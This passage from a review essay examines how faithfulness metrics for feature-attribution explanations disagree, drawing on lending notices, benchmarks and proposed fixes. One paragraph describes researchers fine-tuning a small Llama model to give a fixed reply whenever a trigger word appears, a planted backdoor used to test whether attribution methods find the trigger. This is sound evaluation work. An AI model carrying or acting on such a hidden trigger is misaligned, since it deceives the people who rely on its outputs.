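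| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average number of model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (the score rises as more important words return) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between importance and output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
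| Whether deleting the top word flips the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Most of the failures in the last row are ties, which is why it looks much worse than chance. Deleting a single word rarely flips a decision, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but their test supports a weaker conclusion. It can detect metrics that are too noisy or too coarse to tell real explanations from random ones, which is a form of measurement error. It can't show which of two real explanations is more faithful, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked two explanations in opposite orders in the earlier four-feature example. The test also assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones, which isn't always safe. Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no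 better than random rankings on photographs.

### Known answers for tabular data

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the bank Capital One compared three faithfulness metrics on one synthetic and four public datasets. They explained neural networks and linear models with integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, using four kinds of baseline for each, and included random explanations as a control.

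Two of the metrics perturb features. The prediction gap on important features measures how far the output moves when the top k features change, and the ablation score tracks the model's performance as features change in order of importance. The other metric, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of a method's explanations with the shape of every other method's, without running the model on changed inputs. The method whose explanations are closest in shape to the rest scores best.

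Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus among the metrics, but their top rankings show more agreement. On all five datasets, the ablation score and the prediction gap gave the same top three combinations of method and baseline, in the same order. Only bottleneck distance gave different results. It measures how similar a method is to the other methods, so if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably rank a bad one highest. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it contains no notion of a faithful explanation. Much of the disagreement at the top of the rankings therefore comes from the first cause, here the use of the name "faithfulness" for a measure of similarity.

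The second cause appears when only the settings of the prediction gap change. On a dataset of spam emails with 57 features, the best baseline for integrated gradients was one from the opposite class for k up to 11, the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median for larger k. Barr and colleagues note that there is no theory for choosing k. The kind of perturbation also mattered. With Gaussian noise, random explanations could score higher than explanations that used the median baseline.

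Another such setting is how categories are treated. Software often splits a category such as occupation into many yes-or-no columns. In the census dataset, this turns eight categories into 100 columns. The ablation curves changed considerably when the researchers treated each category as one feature again.

For the third cause, they used a linear model whose explanations they could write down exactly, as each feature's value times its coefficient. They then shuffled a growing share of these explanations among the inputs, making each version less faithful than the last. The ablation score fell steadily. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until the share passed one half, and the prediction gap did not fall steadily. This is the strongest of their tests because it doesn't compare one doubtful metric with another. Still, value times coefficient is correct only for a baseline of zero, and a metric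 that works on a linear model may fail where features interact.

Tomsett and colleagues also tried to create images with known explanations, but managed it only for very simple models. The results from those models did not predict what happened with their larger network.

### Checking metrics without known answers

As Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, the correct explanation is unknown for most neural networks, so nobody can directly verify that a metric measures what it should. In their example, a network read handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, and plain gradients ranked first of three explanation methods on one faithfulness metric and last on another.

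MetaQuantus is a proposed framework for testing a metric's reliability without needing correct answers. It checks that the metric's score barely changes after a minor perturbation of the input or the model's weights, which leaves the prediction the same, and that the score changes clearly after a disruptive perturbation, such as randomisation.

These checks can expose measurement error and help people choose settings that reduce it. They can't show whether a metric measures the right property, because a metric can consistently measure the wrong one. The first check may also penalise a metric when its score changes correctly. When the loan applicant loses the guarantor, the approval stands, but the infidelity of the Shapley values under single deletions triples, from 1/18 to 1/6. That change is correct, since the new attribution predicts the effects of single deletions less well than the old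 one. The second check is subject to part of the dispute over randomised networks, in which Binder and colleagues argued that some similarity after randomisation is correct.

More recent evidence suggests that metric settings remain a problem. Shanklin and colleagues describe work by Azzolin and colleagues (2025) on graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. Azzolin and colleagues wrote the faithfulness metrics for these networks with explicit parameters and recommended setting them according to the task. They also questioned whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for such networks. In their 2026 review, Dembinsky and colleagues still leave the question of when metrics agree to future research.

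The problem also affects explanations that language models write in their own words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no tests of faithfulness to such explanations for common-sense questions. Averaged over four models, the tests gave opposite results 48% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would. This is partly because one test was more lenient, passing the explanation in about 70% of the disagreements.

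### Effects on rankings and published results

A leaderboard of explanation methods partly ranks how well each method suits the chosen metric. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, changing the colour used for missing pixels could move SHAP into first place. Among the chest X-ray networks, which network was most stable depended on both the explanation method and the similarity measure.

Results from different papers are also hard to pool. Hedström and colleagues point out that faithfulness scores differ in range and direction, since one metric returns a correlation and another an area, and high values are good for some and bad for others. Converting the scores to ranks puts them on a common scale but still combines measures of different properties. If a benchmark includes comprehensiveness at five cut-offs and sufficiency at one, an average over the six gives comprehensiveness five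 times the weight of sufficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for combined scores, including weighted sums and harmonic means, but no agreement on how to build one.

Authors who introduce a method can choose a metric that favours it, perhaps without noticing. If two methods are equally good and each of five independent metrics is equally likely to favour either one, the chance that at least one metric favours the authors' method is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the chance, but each also has settings that can change which method scores higher. These experiments show that authors have this freedom, but they don't measure how often authors use it.

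A related risk is that a method may directly optimise the metric later used to evaluate it. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that this is common for counterfactuals and for simpler models that imitate a complicated one, and that the score may then stop being a useful check. Infidelity has the same weakness, because Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the attribution that scores best under any chosen perturbations.

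### Choosing between conflicting explanations

People often have to decide which of two explanations of the same prediction to believe, and this is when a trustworthy metric would be most useful. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) measured how often explanation methods conflict and studied how practitioners respond. According to Sarpong and Commey, the paper compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

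*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* concludes that the practitioners it studied had no official or consistent way to resolve conflicts between explanations. It also cites the lack of reliable, general-purpose metrics as an obstacle. Practitioners who use metrics to choose between conflicting explanations may find that the metrics disagree too.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, review how people respond when explanations disagree. Some lose trust and reject the whole system, while others choose an explanation on questionable grounds, such as the popularity of the method behind it. When the company's interests conflict with the user's, the company can pick the explanation that makes an unfair decision look reasonable. Bove and colleagues discuss the choice of explanation, but a company that can also choose the metric has a further advantage,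 because it can pick one that gives its preferred explanation a good score.

### Metrics that answer different questions

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Bove and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP rely on different assumptions, so their explanations should differ even when both are faithful. Barr and colleagues suggest that metrics can also legitimately differ, because people choose them to suit the application, as they do with measures of a classifier's accuracy.

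Shanklin and colleagues give an example from American lending, where a bank that refuses credit has to tell the applicant the principal reasons. Suppose the model's log-odds of default rise by 4 if an applicant has both a short credit history and high use of existing credit, but not if only one of these is present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. For an applicant with all four problems, compared with an approved applicant who has none, the figures are:

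| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, the Shapley values give late payments and inquiries, whereas the last column gives credit history and use of credit. Both are correct. The Shapley values divide the whole difference between the two applicants without counting anything twice. The last column shows where a single correction would help most, which matters if, for example, the record of the applicant's credit use contains a mistake. But single corrections don't work in general, because they miss any penalty that either of two problems can trigger on its own, just as single deletions miss savings and the guarantor in the loan model.

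Ranking notices by one column will therefore give a different order from ranking them by the other, and more data or better estimates won't change that. Treating the difference between the two metrics as noise and averaging it away would be a mistake.

This defence covers only differences that correspond to questions somebody might ask. Few people who want to know why a model marked an email as spam care about the effect of changing 12 features rather than 11, but that difference changed which method won in Barr and colleagues' experiment. The defence also doesn't cover the edge detector's good scores, because an edge detector gives no information about the network.

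As Shanklin and colleagues allow, the choice of baseline can be part of the question or part of the method for answering it. In the lending example, comparing the applicant with someone who was barely approved answers a different question from comparing them with an ideal customer. The colour that replaces a missing pixel, however, is usually an attempt to represent the pixel's absence. When SHAP comes out ahead with random colours and behind with the average colour, the two results are therefore competing answers to the same question.

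## Proposals for fixing the definitions

Some researchers want a formal statement of the problem before anyone builds an explanation method. Others would choose a definition of faithfulness for each use, standardise what papers report, or judge explanations by how well people perform when using them. A few would stop trying to explain complicated models to their users.

### Problems before methods

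Haufe and colleagues blame the confusion on the order in which researchers work. A typical paper introduces an algorithm and then applies it to a few datasets to show that it is useful, so the algorithm ends up defining the problem it solves. Their example is LIME, whose inventors never specified which features were correct to highlight. LIME minimises a stated error, but the error depends on how the user defines "near the input", and the method includes no criterion for choosing the right definition.

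They propose the reverse order. Developers would first find out what people need to know, then turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method. They would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Once the method is correct, they would improve secondary qualities such as stability.

The problem an explanation must solve would depend on who is asking. A regulator may ask whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex, a doctor whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which features the model does not need. Haufe and colleagues argue that no existing method can answer all three questions.

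Research on recourse, the task of finding changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, shows the value of defining a problem formally. Karimi and colleagues defined recourse as finding the smallest intervention that gives the desired output, given a model of how the features affect one another. In the loan example, the refused applicant (0,0,0) needs an income and either savings or a guarantor, but getting a job is the only intervention needed if people with an income go on to build up savings. The definition also showed that solving the problem in general requires complete causal knowledge, which observational data cannot supply. Karimi and colleagues then designed methods that need only partial knowledge.

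Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that a formal problem definition matches what people wanted to know, and they suggest that teams from several disciplines agree on the definition. Their statistical association property shows the risk of a mismatch. When two features predict the target only through their product, the property forbids crediting either one.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis from 617 explainability papers at three large machine learning conferences. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. An error rate that high could badly distort the 11% figure,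 but it is too low to explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

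Their checklist for new papers requires a precise goal, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. Unlike Haufe and colleagues, they accept a goal that is not fully mathematical, provided it specifies what to explain and to whom. For example, they define an explanation as complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use, so somebody still has to decide how much is enough.

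A common objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that anyone could measure whether deep learning's predictions improved, while explanation research has no such clear sign of progress. In their survey, 26 of the 34 respondents found explanations at least moderately helpful without agreed definitions, which gives the objection some support. But people who found explanations useless may have been less likely to take part, and an explanation can seem helpful without being accurate.

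### Benchmarks with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most trained networks. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore built networks whose weights they set by hand. Each network has one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in programming checks one function. In one network, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a numerical feature. In another, the two features interact, as when salary counts differently for younger and older borrowers. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

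These are the mean squared errors of four methods against the known answers, averaged over five trials (low is good):

| Method | Cancelling features, built by hand | Cancelling features, trained | Interacting features, built by hand | Interacting features, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
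| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

On the hand-built networks, Shapley value sampling is much better than integrated gradients when features cancel, and integrated gradients is exactly right when features interact. On the trained networks, the two methods perform too similarly to tell apart in either test. Someone choosing between them based on the hand-built results would therefore expect a difference that the trained networks don't show.

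Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves fewer gradients at zero. This cannot fully explain the results for integrated gradients, because that method gives identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. The trained networks must have computed somewhat different functions, and they made prediction errors on the data with cancelling features. These errors also make the scores harder to interpret, because an attribution that accurately described a trained network's mistakes would lose points when compared with the known answer for the hand-built network.

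KernelSHAP's high errors are probably weak evidence against its definition of importance. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same Shapley values when they use the same baseline, so a gap as large as 0.470 against 0.055 must come mostly from estimation. Lee and colleagues blame KernelSHAP's linear approximation, but with enough samples KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values even for non-linear models.

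The known answers depend on a definition, because knowing every weight of a model doesn't determine how to divide credit between features that interact. Lee and colleagues derived them by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually 0. Suppose a similar benchmark included the loan model and took the effect of deleting each feature alone as the right answer. For the applicant (1,1,1), that answer is (1, 0, 0), and the Shapley values would have an error of 1/18. If the benchmark took the Shapley values as the right answer instead, (1, 0, 0) would have the same error.

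Some cases are not open to such disputes. In one of the hand-built networks, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. A popular software library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a network, gave them so much credit that its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the library. The error fell to 0 when they explained the scores instead of the probabilities and applied the normalisation that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend for this case.

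They also fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. An explanation of that reply should point to the trigger word. They made two versions, one of which reacted to the word more reliably but was worse at other tasks. The scores measure how much of the attribution falls on the trigger word, so high is good:

| Method | More reliable version | Other version |
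|---|---|---|
| Deleting one part of the text at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but their scores differed. Even for a closely related model, a high score did not predict how much of the attribution would be in the right place.

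Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not reflect real-world performance. Haufe and colleagues also consider benchmarks only partial validation, useful mainly for finding counterexamples. Failure on a network simple enough to check shows a fault, as it did in DeepLIFT's software, but a method that passes may still fail on a larger network.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

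The general requirement of faithfulness leaves open how to read an explanation and how to test it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose choosing a definition for each use, based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They try this out on the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they reject.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues quote, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders that use credit scoring systems also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The first condition resembles soundness and the second resembles completeness, but neither has a formula, and lenders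 may choose their own method for selecting reasons. A notice gives reasons without numbers, since lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notice requirement still applied in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that it covers decisions by complex algorithms, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. A final rule in 2026 kept the notice requirement but removed the effects test, which covered lending practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate.

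Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons to give a refused applicant, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and selects the factors with the largest Shapley values.

In the lending example from the previous section, a notice giving two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries, which have Shapley values of 3 and 2.5. A short credit history and high use of credit have values of only 2 each, although correcting either would lower the log-odds of default by 4.

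Now suppose the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the limit for approval. Correcting the credit history or the use of credit would be enough to get the loan, but correcting only the late payments or only the inquiries would not.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the bank's procedure is equivalent to maximising a variant of the faithfulness correlation. It ranks all notices N with k reasons in the same order as

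Corr( fall in the log-odds when the factors in D take their reference values, |N ∩ D| / k ),

where D is a random set of factors, drawn with weights that come from the Shapley formula. Here are the results for three possible notices:

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Correlation | Sum of the falls from correcting each factor alone | Fall from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
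| Late payments, inquiries | **5.5** | **0.69** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, use of credit | 4 | 0.43 | **8** | 4 |
| Credit history, late payments | 5 | 0.60 | 7 | **7** |

The first notice is best according to the Shapley values and the correlation, the second according to single corrections, and the third according to correcting both factors. Replacing credit history with use of credit in the third notice gives the same numbers. The bank could not use the correlation as independent evidence for its choice, because it always agrees with the procedure.

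The notice's comprehensiveness is the fall that results from correcting both factors. This measure favours naming only one of the interacting factors, since correcting the second as well achieves nothing more. That would suit an applicant who intends to fix everything listed, but not one whose record contains a mistake about the use of credit, because the third notice gives this person no reason to check that entry. Feasibility also matters, because people can pay off a credit card but can't quickly acquire a longer credit history.

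Shanklin and colleagues argue that the Shapley ranking makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. But they add that the notices are also meant to help applicants improve their position and find errors, which favours the factors whose correction would help most. They leave the question open and don't propose ranking by single corrections instead.

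Shanklin and colleagues prefer a barely approved customer as the reference profile, because a notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval. The choice of profile can change which feature contributes most. Suppose each late payment adds 1 to the log-odds and each inquiry adds 0.5, and the applicant has 4 late payments and 10 inquiries. Compared with an ideal customer with neither, inquiries contribute 5 and late payments 4. Compared with a barely approved customer with 1 late payment and 6 inquiries, late payments contribute 3 and inquiries 2. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows the second comparison, although their example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

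The official interpretation supports this preference less clearly than they suggest. A lender could follow either of its two example methods, one of which compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and the other with all applicants.

The rules do give a clear answer on one older dispute, which is that an explanation for this use should be true to the model. Suppose a lender's model uses a factor only to remove irrelevant variation from another. Under Haufe and colleagues' property, the factor would have no importance because it isn't associated with default. But the notice has to describe the factors the lender actually scored, whether or not they predict default by themselves.

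Choosing definitions by use may still leave too much freedom. Even in this case, with a detailed legal text and a published procedure, Shanklin and colleagues could settle the reference profile only roughly and could not settle how to treat interactions. They left the other parts of the metric to future work. A lender could choose whichever remaining definition produces the least awkward reasons. They propose that lenders should report the definition they chose and justify it, so that others can challenge it. This makes a self-serving choice easier to detect, but someone with the authority to reject it must still check the report.

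### Shared terms and reporting checklists

A more modest proposal is to keep all the existing definitions and have authors state which ones they used. Reviews of the vocabulary help readers match up the names, but they don't show which formula and settings a given paper used.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
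| The question | The model and the output to explain; what counts as a feature; the baseline |
| The method | How it represents absent features; the path or sampling scheme; which axioms it satisfies; the approximation error |
| The evidence | A randomisation test; at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

In the loan model, for example, a completed checklist would show that the Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (11/24, 1/12, 1/12) for the same applicant differ only because they use different baselines.

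Sarpong and Commey also suggest a routine for investigating a disagreement between two methods. The investigator first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The investigator then compares their baselines and their treatment of absent features, and measures each method's approximation error against a run with more computation. The investigator should report that the methods really disagree only if all of these match.

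The checklist makes choices visible but doesn't restrict them. Authors can still pick whichever of several faithfulness metrics favours their method. A score also means little without a standard of comparison. Sarpong and Commey's sample report for a credit-risk model gives an infidelity of 0.012 but doesn't indicate whether that is good. The sample also omits a stability metric, which their own checklist requires. They offer the checklist as a proposal and don't claim that the research community has adopted it.

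It gives no single formal definition of the four properties either. It uses an existing formula for additive completeness and several for faithfulness and stability, but has no item for soundness.

Official guidance is even vaguer. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that Haufe and colleagues quote requires high-risk systems to let the people who deploy them interpret the output and "use it appropriately". Nobody could turn that phrase into a metric without further decisions. Haufe and colleagues also examined guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and a preliminary standard from the German Institute for Standardization, and found these documents too abstract to give concrete rules for particular uses.

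### Performance on a task

Moshkovitz and colleagues would make usefulness the final test of an explanation. They want experiments that measure whether it helps people do a specific job better, such as finding a bug or auditing a decision. Asking people whether it seems faithful or satisfying would not count.

Because such studies are expensive, they propose using automatic metrics as substitutes, but only after researchers have shown that a metric predicts performance on the task. Researchers would then have to test whether stability is valuable. Auditors might make fewer mistakes with stable explanations while developers find more bugs with unstable ones, in which case a stability metric would be a good substitute for studies of auditors but not of developers.

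This would replace arguments about definitions with measurements, but of a different property. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, highlighting random punctuation whenever a model is wrong improves people's decisions without describing the model's reasoning. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that task performance doesn't fully solve the problem of relating explanations to the model's internals. They also say that someone who only needs to know whether to rely on an output may not need a faithful explanation.

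An accurate explanation could also fail a human study because participants ignored or misunderstood it. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI systems. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people tended to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Haufe and colleagues therefore consider human studies important but insufficient on their own.

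The credit notices show why a test of usefulness cannot replace a test of accuracy. The law requires lenders to give their actual reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a lender instead told every refused applicant to pay bills on time and reduce debt. Many would follow the advice and have more success with their next application, but some of them would have been given false reasons for the refusal.

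### Certification without explanation

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, doubt that better definitions can fix the field's problems. They criticize attempts to win users' trust by explaining complicated models after training. They argue, among other things, that such explanations face a paradox. They treat an explanation as a second, simpler model that stands in for the first. If the second model were completely faithful, it would show how the first works, so the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. As long as the first model remains a black box, the explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

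The argument is persuasive for explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, but it doesn't cover narrower claims. A solver can prove that a particular applicant's income and savings guarantee the model's approval. That statement is true of the model, though it doesn't describe how the model reaches its output or what it does with other applicants. Such proofs remain impractical for very large models because they take too much computation, not because of a paradox. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree also avoids the problem, because a partial account can be accurate enough for its purpose.

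Afroogh and colleagues propose certification instead of explanations for users. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and users would rely on the experts, as patients take medicines without understanding how they work. They cite a study in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct verdicts on news claims. They also point out that a good saliency map of a mammogram may only highlight a lesion the radiologist has already found, without helping them decide whether to take a biopsy.

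Certification would answer some questions better than an attribution can. A hospital that wants to know how often a system misses tumours should measure that directly. But a good record on past cases doesn't show why the system succeeds. Haufe and colleagues mention a case in which explanation methods helped researchers discover that a watermark on some images was giving a classifier a misleading cue. If the test images had carried the same watermark, the classifier could have passed certification and then failed on images without it.

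Lending adds two difficulties. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so experts cannot fully check the model's predictions about them. Even a well-tested model will also refuse some applicants, who are still entitled to reasons and may need them to find an error in their records. If the model is certified as right 95% of the time, a refused applicant still can't tell whether it was wrong in their case.

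Afroogh and colleagues still accept explanation tools for debugging, and one of the four parts of their programme is the faithful technical study of a model's workings, without any claim to explain the world. Haufe is a co-author, as is Alvarez-Melis, who helped introduce the Lipschitz measure of stability. Developers who use explanation tools to find faults will still need to know which tool describes the model accurately. *Beyond Explainable AI* gives a working definition of faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation accurately represents what the model computes, but it gives no formula for that degree.
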